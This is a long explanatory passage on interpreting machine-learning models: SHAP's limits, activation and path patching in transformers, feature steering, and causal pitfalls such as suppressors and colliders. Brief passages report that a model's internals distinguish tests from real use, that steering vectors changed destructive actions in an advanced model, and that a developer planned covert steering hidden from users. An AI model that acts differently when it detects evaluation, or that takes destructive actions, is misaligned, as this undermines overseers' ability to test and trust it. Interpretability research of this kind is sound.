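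Marques-Silva and colleagues blame the value function for these errors, not Shapley's formula. They propose setting v(S) to 1 if fixing the features in S at their current values guarantees the same prediction, or a close enough one, and to 0 otherwise. Irrelevant features then always get a score of 0. In the two-feature example, the first feature gets a score of 1 and the second gets 0.

On tabular data and handwritten digits, the new scores and those from the SHAP software gave almost unrelated rankings of the features, even though both used the same samples. This doesn't show which ranking is right. The new scores are also limited for what-if questions because they are never negative, so they can identify features that hold the prediction in place but not whether to raise or lower them.

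### Why 4 and not 1?

Supporters of SHAP can reply that it was never meant to answer the question these critics are testing it on. Kumar and colleagues say SHAP scores can answer the question "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?" For x² at −2, the question is why the output is 4 rather than the average of 1. The answer is that x is −2, and the score of +3 is correct. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves limits on rankings of correlated features. Retraining the same network with a different random seed can reverse the order of two such features up to half the time. The paper similarly presents its result as a limit on explaining any single model, not as a criticism of SHAP, which correctly calculates each model's Shapley values.

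This defence is sound, but it gives up the reading that many users want. Kumar and colleagues add that the contrast with the average output can itself be odd. If a model outputs 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, and approves 60% of applicants, the average output is 0.6, which no applicant can get. Using one successful applicant as the baseline avoids this, but SHAP still averages many contributions, and the effect of replacing a single entry with that person's value is only one of them. Kumar and colleagues also cite a survey in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's results and still relied on them to decide whether a model was ready for use.

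A second reply is that the theorem describes a worst case. A user who knows something about the model can often rule out the kinds of model that cause the problem. If the user knows that the bank's model is linear, a score of 30 for savings of 3 means that each unit of savings adds 10 to the model's output, so the user can calculate the effect of any change to that entry.

Even for x², comparing two scores shows what a change in x would do to the output. The score is 3 at x = −2 and 0 at x = −1, and the difference of −3 is exactly the change in the output as x moves from −2 to −1. The same holds for every model that adds up separate functions of its features. In these models, a plot of a feature's marginal scores against its values has the same shape as the feature's function, so users can read the effect of a change from the plot, though not from a single point on it.

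Neither kind of knowledge is usually available for a large network. The computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg argued in a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, described by Jessica Hullman on a statistics blog, that SHAP's guarantees hold in the simple settings where people least need explanations. For a deep network whose features interact, each score averages over a vast number of feature combinations. Experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues support this concern, because SHAP did badly on networks trained in the normal way rather than designed to defeat it.

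### Querying the model directly

Calculating a second SHAP score at a new value requires running the model there, so users can instead compare the model's outputs at the old and new values. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this comparison once users have decided which question they want to answer.

For the spurious-feature task, the test draws n random values of the feature from the neighbourhood and runs the model on each. It rejects the hypothesis that the model is constant if any output differs. The specificity is 1, because a model that is constant there will never produce a difference. The sensitivity is

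1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where ε sets how large a variation the user wants to detect, and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change as the feature changes. The fraction 2ε/(Lδ) is the chance that a single random value reveals the variation. It depends on L because an output that can only change slowly can't depart from its usual level and return within a tiny interval. The whole formula is one minus the probability that all n attempts miss. If the fraction is 0.2, ten runs detect the variation 89% of the time and twenty runs 99% of the time.

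The number of model evaluations needed grows quickly if several features can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example with ten features that takes about 20,000 evaluations. A figure of this size follows if each feature has a 0.4 chance of success. One random row then succeeds on all ten features with a probability of 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000, and 20,000 rows include at least one success 88% of the time. An exact marginal SHAP calculation for ten features with 100 background rows takes more evaluations, about 100,000. But for an image with thousands of pixels, blindly sampling every combination is impossible, so the user has to decide which changes are worth testing.

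Many questions need far fewer runs, because the person asking already has a change in mind. If the loan applicant wants to know how the model would respond to savings of 4 instead of 3, the bank can change that input and run the model once more. This gives the exact result for that change without an attribution method.

*Responsiveness Verification* (2025) develops this approach for cases where people can change their features in many ways. It samples from the inputs that a person could reach and estimates how often and by how much the predictions change. It needs no access to the model's weights. The sampling can also include indirect changes. For example, someone who writes more posts on a website may also share more links, so the sampling can raise both counts together. The analyst has to specify these connections, just as causal Shapley values require a graph. The model's responses don't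 show whether the connections hold in people's lives.

Shapley values can still be useful after the query if the change involves several features. Suppose an applicant learns that higher savings and a longer employment history would together turn a rejection into an approval, and wants to know how much each contributes. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) divides up the difference between the model's outputs for the original and changed inputs. It breaks each feature's change into small steps and treats the steps as players in the game. The baseline is the applicant's own starting point instead of an average over other people, so the scores add up to the effect of the change on the model's output.

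## The view that causes must be tested inside the network

Changing an input and rerunning the model shows how the change affects the output, but not how the network computes it. The two loan networks always give the same output, but one multiplies savings by 10, while the other computes 10 × (A − B), where unit A holds savings + income and unit B holds income. An auditor using a method that looks only at inputs and outputs can't find out that the second network uses income in its computation.

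An auditor with access to the inside of the second network can test its two routes from income to the output separately. For the applicant with a prediction of 30, lowering income to 0 in A alone reduces the output to 10, and lowering it to 0 in B alone raises the output to 50. These effects of −20 and +20 cancel when the income entry itself changes.

Experiments of this kind are central to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms that trained networks run. Its researchers hold that learning why a network gave an output requires intervening on the activations between input and output, which they do mainly through activation patching.

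### A causal model that researchers can rerun

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, argue for this view by treating the network as a causal graph. Each activation is a variable, and the network's code and weights specify how to compute it from earlier variables. In Pearl's terms, the network is a structural causal model whose equations are all known.

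Analysts who calculate causal Shapley values have to guess how input features such as income and savings influence each other, and a hidden common cause can bias their estimates. Neither problem arises inside a network, because the architecture determines which activations can affect which others, and a researcher can read every activation. The researcher can also set any activation to a chosen value, overriding the influences that normally determine it, so the resulting change in the output needs no correction for confounding.

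Researchers can also observe counterfactuals in a network by running the same sentence through it twice, with and without an intervention. In studies of people this is impossible, since nobody can find out how a patient who died untreated would have fared with the drug. Vig and colleagues consider this the major advantage of studying networks over studying people.

Reading activations alone doesn't have this advantage. Anthropic reported in 2026 that the internal representations of its model Claude Sonnet 5 appear to largely distinguish tests from real use. This association between activations and situations doesn't show whether the model's behaviour depends on the distinction, and the company has so far seen only modest behavioural effects. According to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), observational methods show what a model represents, while interventions show what it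 uses.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network used in today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token's position. This list starts as a representation of the token, and each layer updates it.

Two kinds of component do the updating. An attention head reads the residual streams at its own and earlier positions and moves information from them to the current one. An MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. Both add their results to the stream:

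new stream = old stream + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP layer

After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use for such studies, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Every component adds its output to a shared stream, so that output can reach any later component directly, and the number of possible routes is very large.

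### Three runs and a score

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard procedure with two prompts. The clean input is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model should complete with "Paris". The corrupted input is "The Colosseum is in", which should lead to "Rome". The experiment takes three forward passes, meaning runs of the model from input to output:

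1. Run the model on the clean input and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted input and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted input again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one.

If the third run produces "Paris", the replaced activation carried enough information to change the answer.

Usually the answer changes only partly, so researchers need a measure. The most common one is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". They then express the effect of the patch as a share of the gap between the first two runs:

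recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. The patch closes 4.5 of the 6-point gap between the corrupted and clean runs, so the recovery is 75%. A recovery of 0% means the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and 100% means it restored the clean value.

The researcher repeats the third run for every head or layer of interest. Unlike SHAP scores, the recoveries don't have to sum to a fixed total. If one head passes the crucial information to another, restoring either one alone might recover 75%.

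Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference over the probability of the right answer, partly because the probability can miss components that work against that answer. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) calls logit-difference recovery standard.

The choice of corrupted input matters as much as the baseline does in SHAP, because patching can only reveal components that respond to differences between the original and corrupted inputs. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre locates components that handle the landmark, while translating the prompt into Italian locates those that store the language. If "Angela Merkel is the leader of" is compared with the same prompt about Joe Biden, patching won't find a component that only registers that the answer should be a country, since this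 is true of both prompts.

### Noising and denoising

Denoising, the procedure described above, copies a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the original activation was necessary to maintain the behaviour. The two methods can identify different components.

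Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a small mechanism that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". The corrupted inputs are random words. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the completion, so noising finds both. Denoising the head has no effect, because the neuron still lacks the word "Peace". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean activation contains the result of the earlier steps.

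The opposite happens if either of two heads is enough to produce the answer. Noising one doesn't change the answer because the other still works, but denoising either one restores it.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) says that noising is now the default for measuring a component's importance. It proves that noising and denoising estimate causal quantities that differ by an interaction effect.

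The procedure also works for models that don't produce text. *reward-lens* (2026) is a software library for reward models, which score answers according to human preferences. It uses the preferred answer as the clean input and the rejected one as the corrupted input.

### Gender bias and factual recall

Vig and colleagues applied the idea to gender bias in several versions of GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. To measure how much of this change passed through a particular neuron, they left "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the activation it has for "man". They call the resulting change in the ratio the neuron's indirect effect. Similarly, a drug has an indirect effect on recovery if it causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the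 aspirin affects recovery.

Much of the bias passed through a small part of the network. Some components amplified one another's effects, and larger models were more biased.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) asked where a model retrieves facts. They gave the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the numbers representing the subject, here the Space Needle. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the original residual stream at one layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

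Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the subject's name. To test this, they edited the weights of one such layer to insert false facts, such as the Space Needle being in Paris. On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

A successful edit doesn't confirm that tracing found the right place, because ordinary fine-tuning changed the answer 99.6% of the time. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) later reported surprising differences between where tracing locates a fact and where editing works. The location that tracing finds also depends on how the subject is corrupted. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the subject, the peak in the middle layers was two to five times as high as when they replaced the subject with a similar one, perhaps because noise puts the network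 into states it rarely reaches.

### Path patching and a circuit of 26 heads

Patching a component affects everything that comes after it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching, which isolates one route by sending the replaced activation only to chosen later components. The others still receive the original, just as unit B in the loan network kept the old income when only unit A received the new one. Path patching can therefore show whether a head affects the output directly or through another head. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) extends the method into a general way to state and test claims about where a network does something.

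Wang and colleagues studied sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right completion is "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, and the average difference across all of them was 3.56.

The researchers worked backwards from the output. They took activations from sentences with three unrelated names, which contain no clue to the answer, and patched them into the direct path from each head to the logits. For three heads, this caused a large drop in the logit difference. These heads attended mainly to "Mary", and further tests showed that they copy whatever name they attend to. The researchers then used path patching to find the heads that control where these three attend, and repeated the process back towards the input. They identified 26 heads in seven classes.

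| Class | Heads | Role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous token | 2 | Record at each position which token came before |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect that the second "John" repeats an earlier name |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same repetition with the help of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
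| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over when the name movers are disabled |

Such a set of components is called a circuit. This one uses the second "John" to detect a repetition, then discards the repeated name and copies the other one. A SHAP score could show that the second "John" matters to the answer, but not how the network uses it.

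To check the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of all other heads with averages from the three-name sentences. The circuit kept 87% of the original logit difference. But they left the MLP layers intact, so the 26 heads aren't the whole mechanism. They discovered the backups when disabling all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%. By searching deliberately, they also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

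If the network works as the circuit suggests, and rules out whichever name occurs twice, then repeating "Mary" should cause errors. When the researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence that repeated "John" instead gave 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. The researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, but the test links a claim about internal parts to behaviour that anyone can observe.

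*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes the study as one of the earliest and best-known circuit analyses.

### Estimating patches with gradients

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its components, and *AtP* (2024) puts the number of candidates in the largest models at billions or more. Attribution patching replaces all these runs with an estimate. It multiplies the change in an activation a by the slope of the measure L at that activation:

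effect ≈ (a_corrupted − a_clean) · ∂L/∂a

The slope comes from the clean run. Since an activation is usually a list of numbers, the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) shows that two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every connection, since the backward pass computes all the slopes at once.

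The estimate is exact if the output depends linearly on the activation. Suppose instead that the output is L = a², with a clean activation of 1 and a corrupted one of 3. The true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The slope at 1 is 2 and the activation changes by 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, half the true effect. If the slope at the clean activation is 0, the estimate is 0 however large the true effect is.

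Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address this with integrated gradients. Their method blends the clean and corrupted inputs in m steps, measures the slope at each step and uses the average:

effect ≈ (a_corrupted − a_clean) · (1/m) Σ ∂L/∂a at blend k

In the a² example, the average slope between 1 and 3 is 4, which gives the correct effect of 8. Hanna and colleagues found that five steps were enough in practice.

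Integrated gradients, which the SHAP software adapts to score a network's inputs, here scores internal connections. Even the simpler formula of attribution patching is "essentially identical" to an older one for input words, according to Hanna and colleagues. Input scores and internal tests therefore share some of their arithmetic. The internal version has a clear advantage because it estimates the effect of a specific replacement, so researchers can check any score that matters by making that replacement.

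Hanna and colleagues tested the circuits that each method found for six tasks in GPT-2 small. They corrupted every connection outside a circuit and measured how much of the model's performance remained. Circuits from integrated gradients did at least as well as those from plain attribution patching, though circuits from exact patching sometimes beat both.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied the errors in models with up to 9 billion parameters. Most of the error came from how later layers respond to the patch, so the curvature of the patched component itself was no guide to it. They correct the estimate by adding

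½ δᵀHδ

where δ is the change in the activation and H contains the second derivatives of the output measure, which describe how the slope changes. For a², this adds ½ × 2 × 2² = 4 and again gives the exact answer. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version that applies the correction in five steps cut the error by up to 82%. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) finds that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2, so a few exact patches in the right places can repair most of an estimate.

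### Interventions on features of large models

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes its patching effect hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe each activation as a combination of a few "features", many of which correspond to one recognisable concept. They can then strengthen, weaken or swap a feature during a run. Strengthening or weakening one to change behaviour is called steering. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which Claude 3 Sonnet talked about the Golden Gate Bridge after the company turned up a feature that responded to mentions of it.

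In 2025, Anthropic's researchers described on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread how they trace chains of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and test them by intervention. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, without changing the prompt, the answer changed to "Sacramento", according to the online notes *mech interp*. This supports the claim that the model first works out the state and then its capital, since a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not have produced the capital of California.

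Anthropic has also intervened on much more capable models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which it steered with vectors that represent emotions. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the company's report, vectors for positive emotions increased destructive actions and vectors for negative ones reduced them. Observing that these representations were active during destructive actions would not have shown whether they contributed to those actions. The experiment shows that changing the representations changes behaviour, but not that they cause destructive actions when nobody is steering the model.

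According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card*, a 2026 review on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic announced that it would use steering as a safeguard in a public model, Claude Fable 5. In a narrow set of cases, it would steer the model without telling the user, to avoid helping develop competing frontier models. After strong criticism, Anthropic changed the policy within 48 hours and now visibly routes such requests to a weaker model.

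Not every feature that responds to a concept is useful for steering. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer behaviour.

Outside researchers mostly work on smaller models with public weights. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used integrated-gradients patching to find circuits for six tasks, including arithmetic and science questions, in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For most tasks, disabling the circuit of attention heads and MLP layers reduced accuracy more than disabling an equally large random set. But disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. These components do cause the right answers, but the model needs most of them for almost everything. Circuits of individual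 neurons were more specific to their tasks, but varied greatly from one example to the next.

### How much a patch can settle

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, write in their textbook that patching lets researchers "make definitive causal claims". For a single patch this is fair. If replacing one activation moves the logit difference from −2 to 2.5, the replacement caused the change, because nothing else differed between the two runs.

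Most claims in the literature, such as "This head moves names", are broader than the sentences in the experiment. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching supports no conclusions about behaviour outside the chosen prompts. The claim about the head also assumes that the patched network is in a state it could reach without patching, and that the head's effect doesn't depend too much on what the other heads are doing. Even a complete list of important heads may not reveal the algorithm they run, so some researchers use causal abstraction, which tests whether the network's variables match those of a simpler causal model. Each of these points needs further experiments.

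Patching requires access to a model's weights. Van Duijn and colleagues note that usually only the developers can do this work on frontier models, which raises doubts about whether others can replicate it.

A patch also changes only the network's computation. The bank could trace every path from the income input to the loan decision and still not know whether an applicant who loses that income will have to spend their savings.

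## Whether a model's use of a feature shows its effect in the world

A network can predict a disease accurately by relying on features that do not cause it. One misreading that Sarpong and Commey list from published applied papers is that a higher attribution means a feature matters more "for the underlying phenomenon". This inference can fail even if the model is perfect and the analyst knows exactly how it uses every input.

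### Breakfast before a blood test

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, against the doctor's instructions. The measured blood glucose is

G = 85 + 0.4 × C + 40 × Y + noise

where C is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast and Y is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for everyone else. The noise has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes affects 15% of patients, and breakfast has no influence on who has it.

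From these assumptions, Martin and Haufe derive the best possible prediction:

P(Y = 1 | G, C) = σ(0.4 × (G − 0.4 × C − 109.3))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The formula subtracts the breakfast's contribution from the glucose reading and treats the rest as evidence about diabetes.

Suppose a patient has C = 100 and G = 140. Breakfast accounts for 40 points of the glucose, which leaves 100. If the patient doesn't have diabetes, the noise must have added 15 points, or 1.5 standard deviations. If they do, the noise must have removed 25 points, or 2.5 standard deviations, which is about seven times less likely. Diabetes was already unlikely, so the model gives it a probability of about 2%.

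| | Carbohydrate entry | Glucose entry | Predicted probability of diabetes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The patient as recorded | 100 | 140 | 2% |
| Someone changes only the carbohydrate entry | 0 | 140 | Almost 100% |
| The patient really skips breakfast | 0 | 100 | 2% |

The input effect of the carbohydrate entry is very large, because the model treats a glucose level of 140 as a sign of diabetes when the entry shows no breakfast. The upstream effect is zero, because skipping breakfast would have lowered this patient's glucose by 40 points with or without diabetes, and the model's subtraction exactly cancels that change. The outcome effect is also zero, because one breakfast doesn't change whether the patient has diabetes.

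Upstream and outcome effects can differ too. Another patient, who did skip breakfast, has a glucose level of 125, and the model gives them a 99.8% probability of diabetes. If an insulin injection lowers their glucose to 100 before the test, the prediction falls to 2%, but if they already had diabetes, they still have it.

### Colliders and suppressors

The carbohydrates a patient ate at breakfast don't help predict diabetes on their own, but they do once the patient's glucose level is known, because they could also explain a high reading. Among all patients with a glucose level of 140, about 61% have diabetes, but among those who also ate 100 units of carbohydrate, only 2% do.

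Glucose is a *collider* here, a variable with arrows coming in from two others. Observing a collider can create a misleading association between its causes, called collider bias, even if they are otherwise independent. For example, the numbers rolled on two dice are independent, but once you know their sum, you can work out one from the other. Comparing patients with the same glucose level creates a false association in this way, whereas comparing patients of the same gender in the drug example removed one.

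Carbohydrate intake is a *suppressor*, a feature that improves a prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another feature. A good model should use it, but that doesn't make it a cause of the outcome.

Shapley values give the suppressor a large score. With the conditional value function, knowing the patient's breakfast alone leaves the probability at 15%, knowing the glucose alone raises it to 61%, and knowing both lowers it to 2%. In percentage points, the scores are

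φ(carbohydrates) = ½ × (15 − 15) + ½ × (2 − 61) ≈ −30

φ(glucose) = ½ × (61 − 15) + ½ × (2 − 15) ≈ 17

A reader could easily mistake the −30 for evidence that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. Switching to another version of SHAP doesn't prevent this mistake. Marginal SHAP also gives carbohydrates a negative score, and Martin and Haufe find that causal Shapley values do too, because the model lowers its prediction when the carbohydrate entry rises.

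*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) summarises earlier work in which several popular attribution methods assigned importance to suppressors, and adds that for Shapley values this may depend on the value function. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) points out that explanation methods don't distinguish suppressors from confounders. An analyst therefore can't tell from a large score whether a feature is a suppressor or a confounder.

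### Setting the context

Martin and Haufe's remedy is called cc-Shapley, short for "causal context Shapley". It changes what a feature Xⱼ contributes to a coalition S to

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

and averages these contributions with the usual Shapley weights. The method still observes the feature it is scoring, but it sets the other features, the context, from outside.

In the breakfast example, setting glucose to 140 cuts the arrows from carbohydrates and diabetes to glucose. Carbohydrates then carry no information about diabetes, so they get a score of 0. When carbohydrates are the context, setting them is the same as observing them, because nothing in the graph influences what the patient eats. Glucose therefore keeps its score of 17. Martin and Haufe prove that a feature always gets a score of 0 if the graph leaves no open path of association between it and the outcome.

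The cc-Shapley scores lack completeness. This patient's probability of diabetes is 13 points below the average, yet the only nonzero score is +17, so the scores can't explain why the prediction is low. They measure association without collider bias, not a feature's effect on the outcome. Glucose gets a positive score although lowering it wouldn't cure diabetes, whereas do-Shapley values, which count only effects on the outcome, are 0 for both features.

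That can still correct a serious mistake. In a second synthetic example, body mass index (BMI) raises the risk of diabetes, from 12% at a BMI of 25 to 27% at a BMI of 35. The model also knows each patient's glucose and average blood sugar, both of which rise with BMI and with diabetes. Among patients with the same readings, weight accounts for more of a heavier patient's sugar levels, and diabetes for less. A high BMI therefore appears to lower the risk under ordinary Shapley values, but to raise it under cc-Shapley values.

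Martin and Haufe also generated 3,000 random linear causal models with eight features each. They measured how the coefficient of one feature changed when they added a second feature to the regression. Where the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it often changed the coefficient considerably, but setting it by intervention left the coefficient almost unchanged. In this experiment, the method used graphs that an algorithm inferred from the data instead of the true graphs. Such inference is possible for linear models whose noise is not normally distributed.

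The researchers also tested real data, using measurements of eight proteins whose causal graph biologists had already worked out. They predicted the concentration of one protein, PKA. Another protein, PKC, had a slight positive association with PKA. Its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley values stayed slightly positive. This evidence is weaker than the synthetic examples because nobody knows the correct scores. The researchers also computed the scores on samples from a causal model they had fitted to the measurements, so any error in the graph would carry over to the results.

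Outside special cases such as the linear models, cc-Shapley needs a graph from an expert. It also assumes that no unrecorded variable influences two of the recorded ones.

### The SHAP project's own warning

The SHAP documentation includes an article, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, that warns against reading SHAP scores as effects on real outcomes. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues wrote it with Lundberg, who created SHAP with Lee. They simulate 10,000 customers who may or may not renew a subscription. Because they wrote the equations behind the simulation, they know the true effect of every feature.

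They trained a model made of decision trees to predict renewal from eight features. Two other variables that influence renewal were hidden from the model: how much a customer needs the product and how many bugs the customer has encountered. The three features with the highest average SHAP scores were the discount, advertising spending and the number of bugs reported. All three scores are misleading about what would happen if the company changed the feature.

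| Feature | Relation to renewal in the SHAP scores | True effect on renewal | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discount | Negative | Slightly positive | Sales staff give larger discounts to customers who need the product less |
| Advertising spending | Positive | None | Spending follows usage and recent upgrades, which do affect renewal |
| Bugs reported | Positive | None | Customers who need the product report more bugs and renew more often |
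| Sales calls | Positive but too small | Positive | The model gives much of the credit to the interactions that calls lead to |
| State of the economy | Positive | Positive | The economy is independent of the other features and the hidden variables |

In the equations, the discount has only a small benefit. The largest discount, which is half the price, would raise a customer's chance of renewing from 50% to 54%. Needing the product has a far stronger effect, which reverses the sign of the association between discounts and renewal.

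The model is still useful for prediction. Customers who report bugs are more likely to renew, so a finance department can use bug reports to help forecast revenue. But adding bugs to the product would drive customers away.

### What double machine learning recovered

Dillon and colleagues then tried to estimate the true effects from the same records with double machine learning. For advertising, the method has three steps:

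1. Train a model to predict advertising spending from the possible confounders.
2. Train another model to predict renewal from the same confounders.
3. Test whether the part of spending that the first model failed to predict is related to the part of renewal that the second failed to predict.

If advertising causes renewals, customers who received more advertising than expected should renew more often than expected. Dillon and colleagues found no evidence of this (p = 0.85). A high p-value can't prove that an effect is zero, but the equations that generated the data give advertising no effect on renewals. The method worked because the records included usage and upgrades, the two variables that determine advertising spending.

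The same method estimated a large negative effect for discounts. It could not adjust for how much customers needed the product, because the records did not contain that information. This made the method's main assumption false, so replacing SHAP with a causal method didn't help.

Sales calls need different treatment because they affect renewal partly through later interactions with the customer. Adjusting for those interactions would remove some of the effect the company wants to measure. When the researchers trained a model on sales calls alone, its SHAP scores came closer to the true effect.

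Dillon and colleagues advise that when a feature's role is uncertain, adjusting for it is generally safer, because unnecessary adjustment tends to hide or split real effects rather than create false ones. The breakfast example is an exception, because an analyst who adjusted for glucose when estimating the effect of breakfast on diabetes would find a strong protective effect that doesn't exist.

### A high score for a feature with no effect

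Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, prove that a feature with no effect on the outcome can outrank all of the outcome's causes. Their example works like two school exams, in physics and chemistry, where each result is the sum of the same three abilities plus its own noise. The abilities and noise terms are all independent and have equal variance. Neither exam influences the other.

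Ma and Tourani use a linear regression to predict scores on one exam from three abilities and scores on another exam. They then use Shapley values to divide the explained variation among these four inputs. The other exam alone explains 56% of the variation, and each ability alone explains 25%. When the regression already includes all three abilities, adding the other exam explains nothing more. Yet that exam's Shapley value is 0.255, compared with 0.165 for each ability.

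These scores come from fitting a new regression for each set of features, so they measure association. Marginal SHAP would do better if the records were complete, because the best regression on all four features gives the other exam a weight of 0. But if the school never measured one of the abilities, the best regression would give a weight of one half to each of the two recorded abilities and to the other exam. Exam results have twice the standard deviation of a single ability, so the other exam's marginal SHAP scores would on average be twice the size of either recorded ability's, even though changing the mark on one exam would not affect the mark on the other.

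Ma and Tourani stress that their examples show only what is possible, and leave open how often it happens. Cheng and colleagues approach the question from the other side and ask when a model's response to an input does identify a cause. They prove that changing an input affects the output, on average, if and only if the feature is a direct cause of the real outcome, under these conditions:

- The records include every relevant variable.
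- No feature is an effect of the outcome.
- The model reproduces the true conditional probabilities exactly.
- The independences in the data match those in the causal graph, so that no effects cancel out by coincidence.

Each example above breaks at least one condition. Glucose is an effect of diabetes, the school's records leave out an ability, and the subscription company doesn't record how much customers need the product. The advertising example shows why the third condition matters. A model with the exact probabilities would not use advertising if it also had usage and upgrades as inputs, but the tree model favoured simple solutions and used advertising as a summary of both.

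In tests on random causal graphs with 40 to 80 variables, the features that affected the model's output matched the true direct causes almost perfectly when the conditions held. When the researchers hid six direct causes that had no recorded causes or effects of their own, the match fell to about 70%. The theorem identifies direct causes but not the size of their total effects, and it leaves out any feature that works entirely through another one, as income might work through savings.

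### Changing the decision without changing the outcome

The difference between predictions and outcomes matters most when people act on an explanation. Suppose a loan applicant borrows money from a friend for a week to make their savings look larger. The borrowed money causes the loan model to predict a higher chance of repayment, but it doesn't make the applicant any better able to repay the bank.

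*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes *acceptance*, a change in the decision, from *improvement*, a change in the real outcome. In its example, a hospital uses a model to turn away visitors who probably have Covid. Because the model relies on symptoms, a visitor who takes cough drops may get in, but is just as likely to be infected as before.

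A causal graph of the features doesn't prevent this. Earlier causal recourse methods use such a graph to work out how one feature affects another, but they still search for the cheapest way to change the prediction. König and colleagues add the real outcome to the graph and search for the cheapest action that satisfies

P(Y = 1 after the action | do(action), the person's current features) ≥ γ

where Y = 1 is the desired outcome and γ is the required probability of improvement. Only actions on causes of Y can help, so the method never recommends cough drops.

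In one simulation, an employer predicts whether programmers have senior-level skills from their experience, education and activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. Skill causes the activity, not the reverse. Both ordinary counterfactual explanations and causal recourse recommended only changes to applicants' GitHub profiles, such as adding more commits (saved changes to code). The applicants were accepted, but almost none became qualified. The new method recommended getting a degree or gaining experience, and most applicants improved.

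The improvement required more effort from the applicants, and the size of the contrast depends on how much effort the researchers assigned to each change. In their simulation, gaining one unit of experience takes as much effort as making 50,000 extra commits, so a method that optimizes only for acceptance will choose the commits. In another simulation, where every feature was a cause of the outcome, causal recourse did lead to improvement in nearly half of cases.

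Improvement can also guarantee acceptance. If the model's average score after an action equals the true probability of improvement, the probability of acceptance is at least

(γ − t) / (1 − t)

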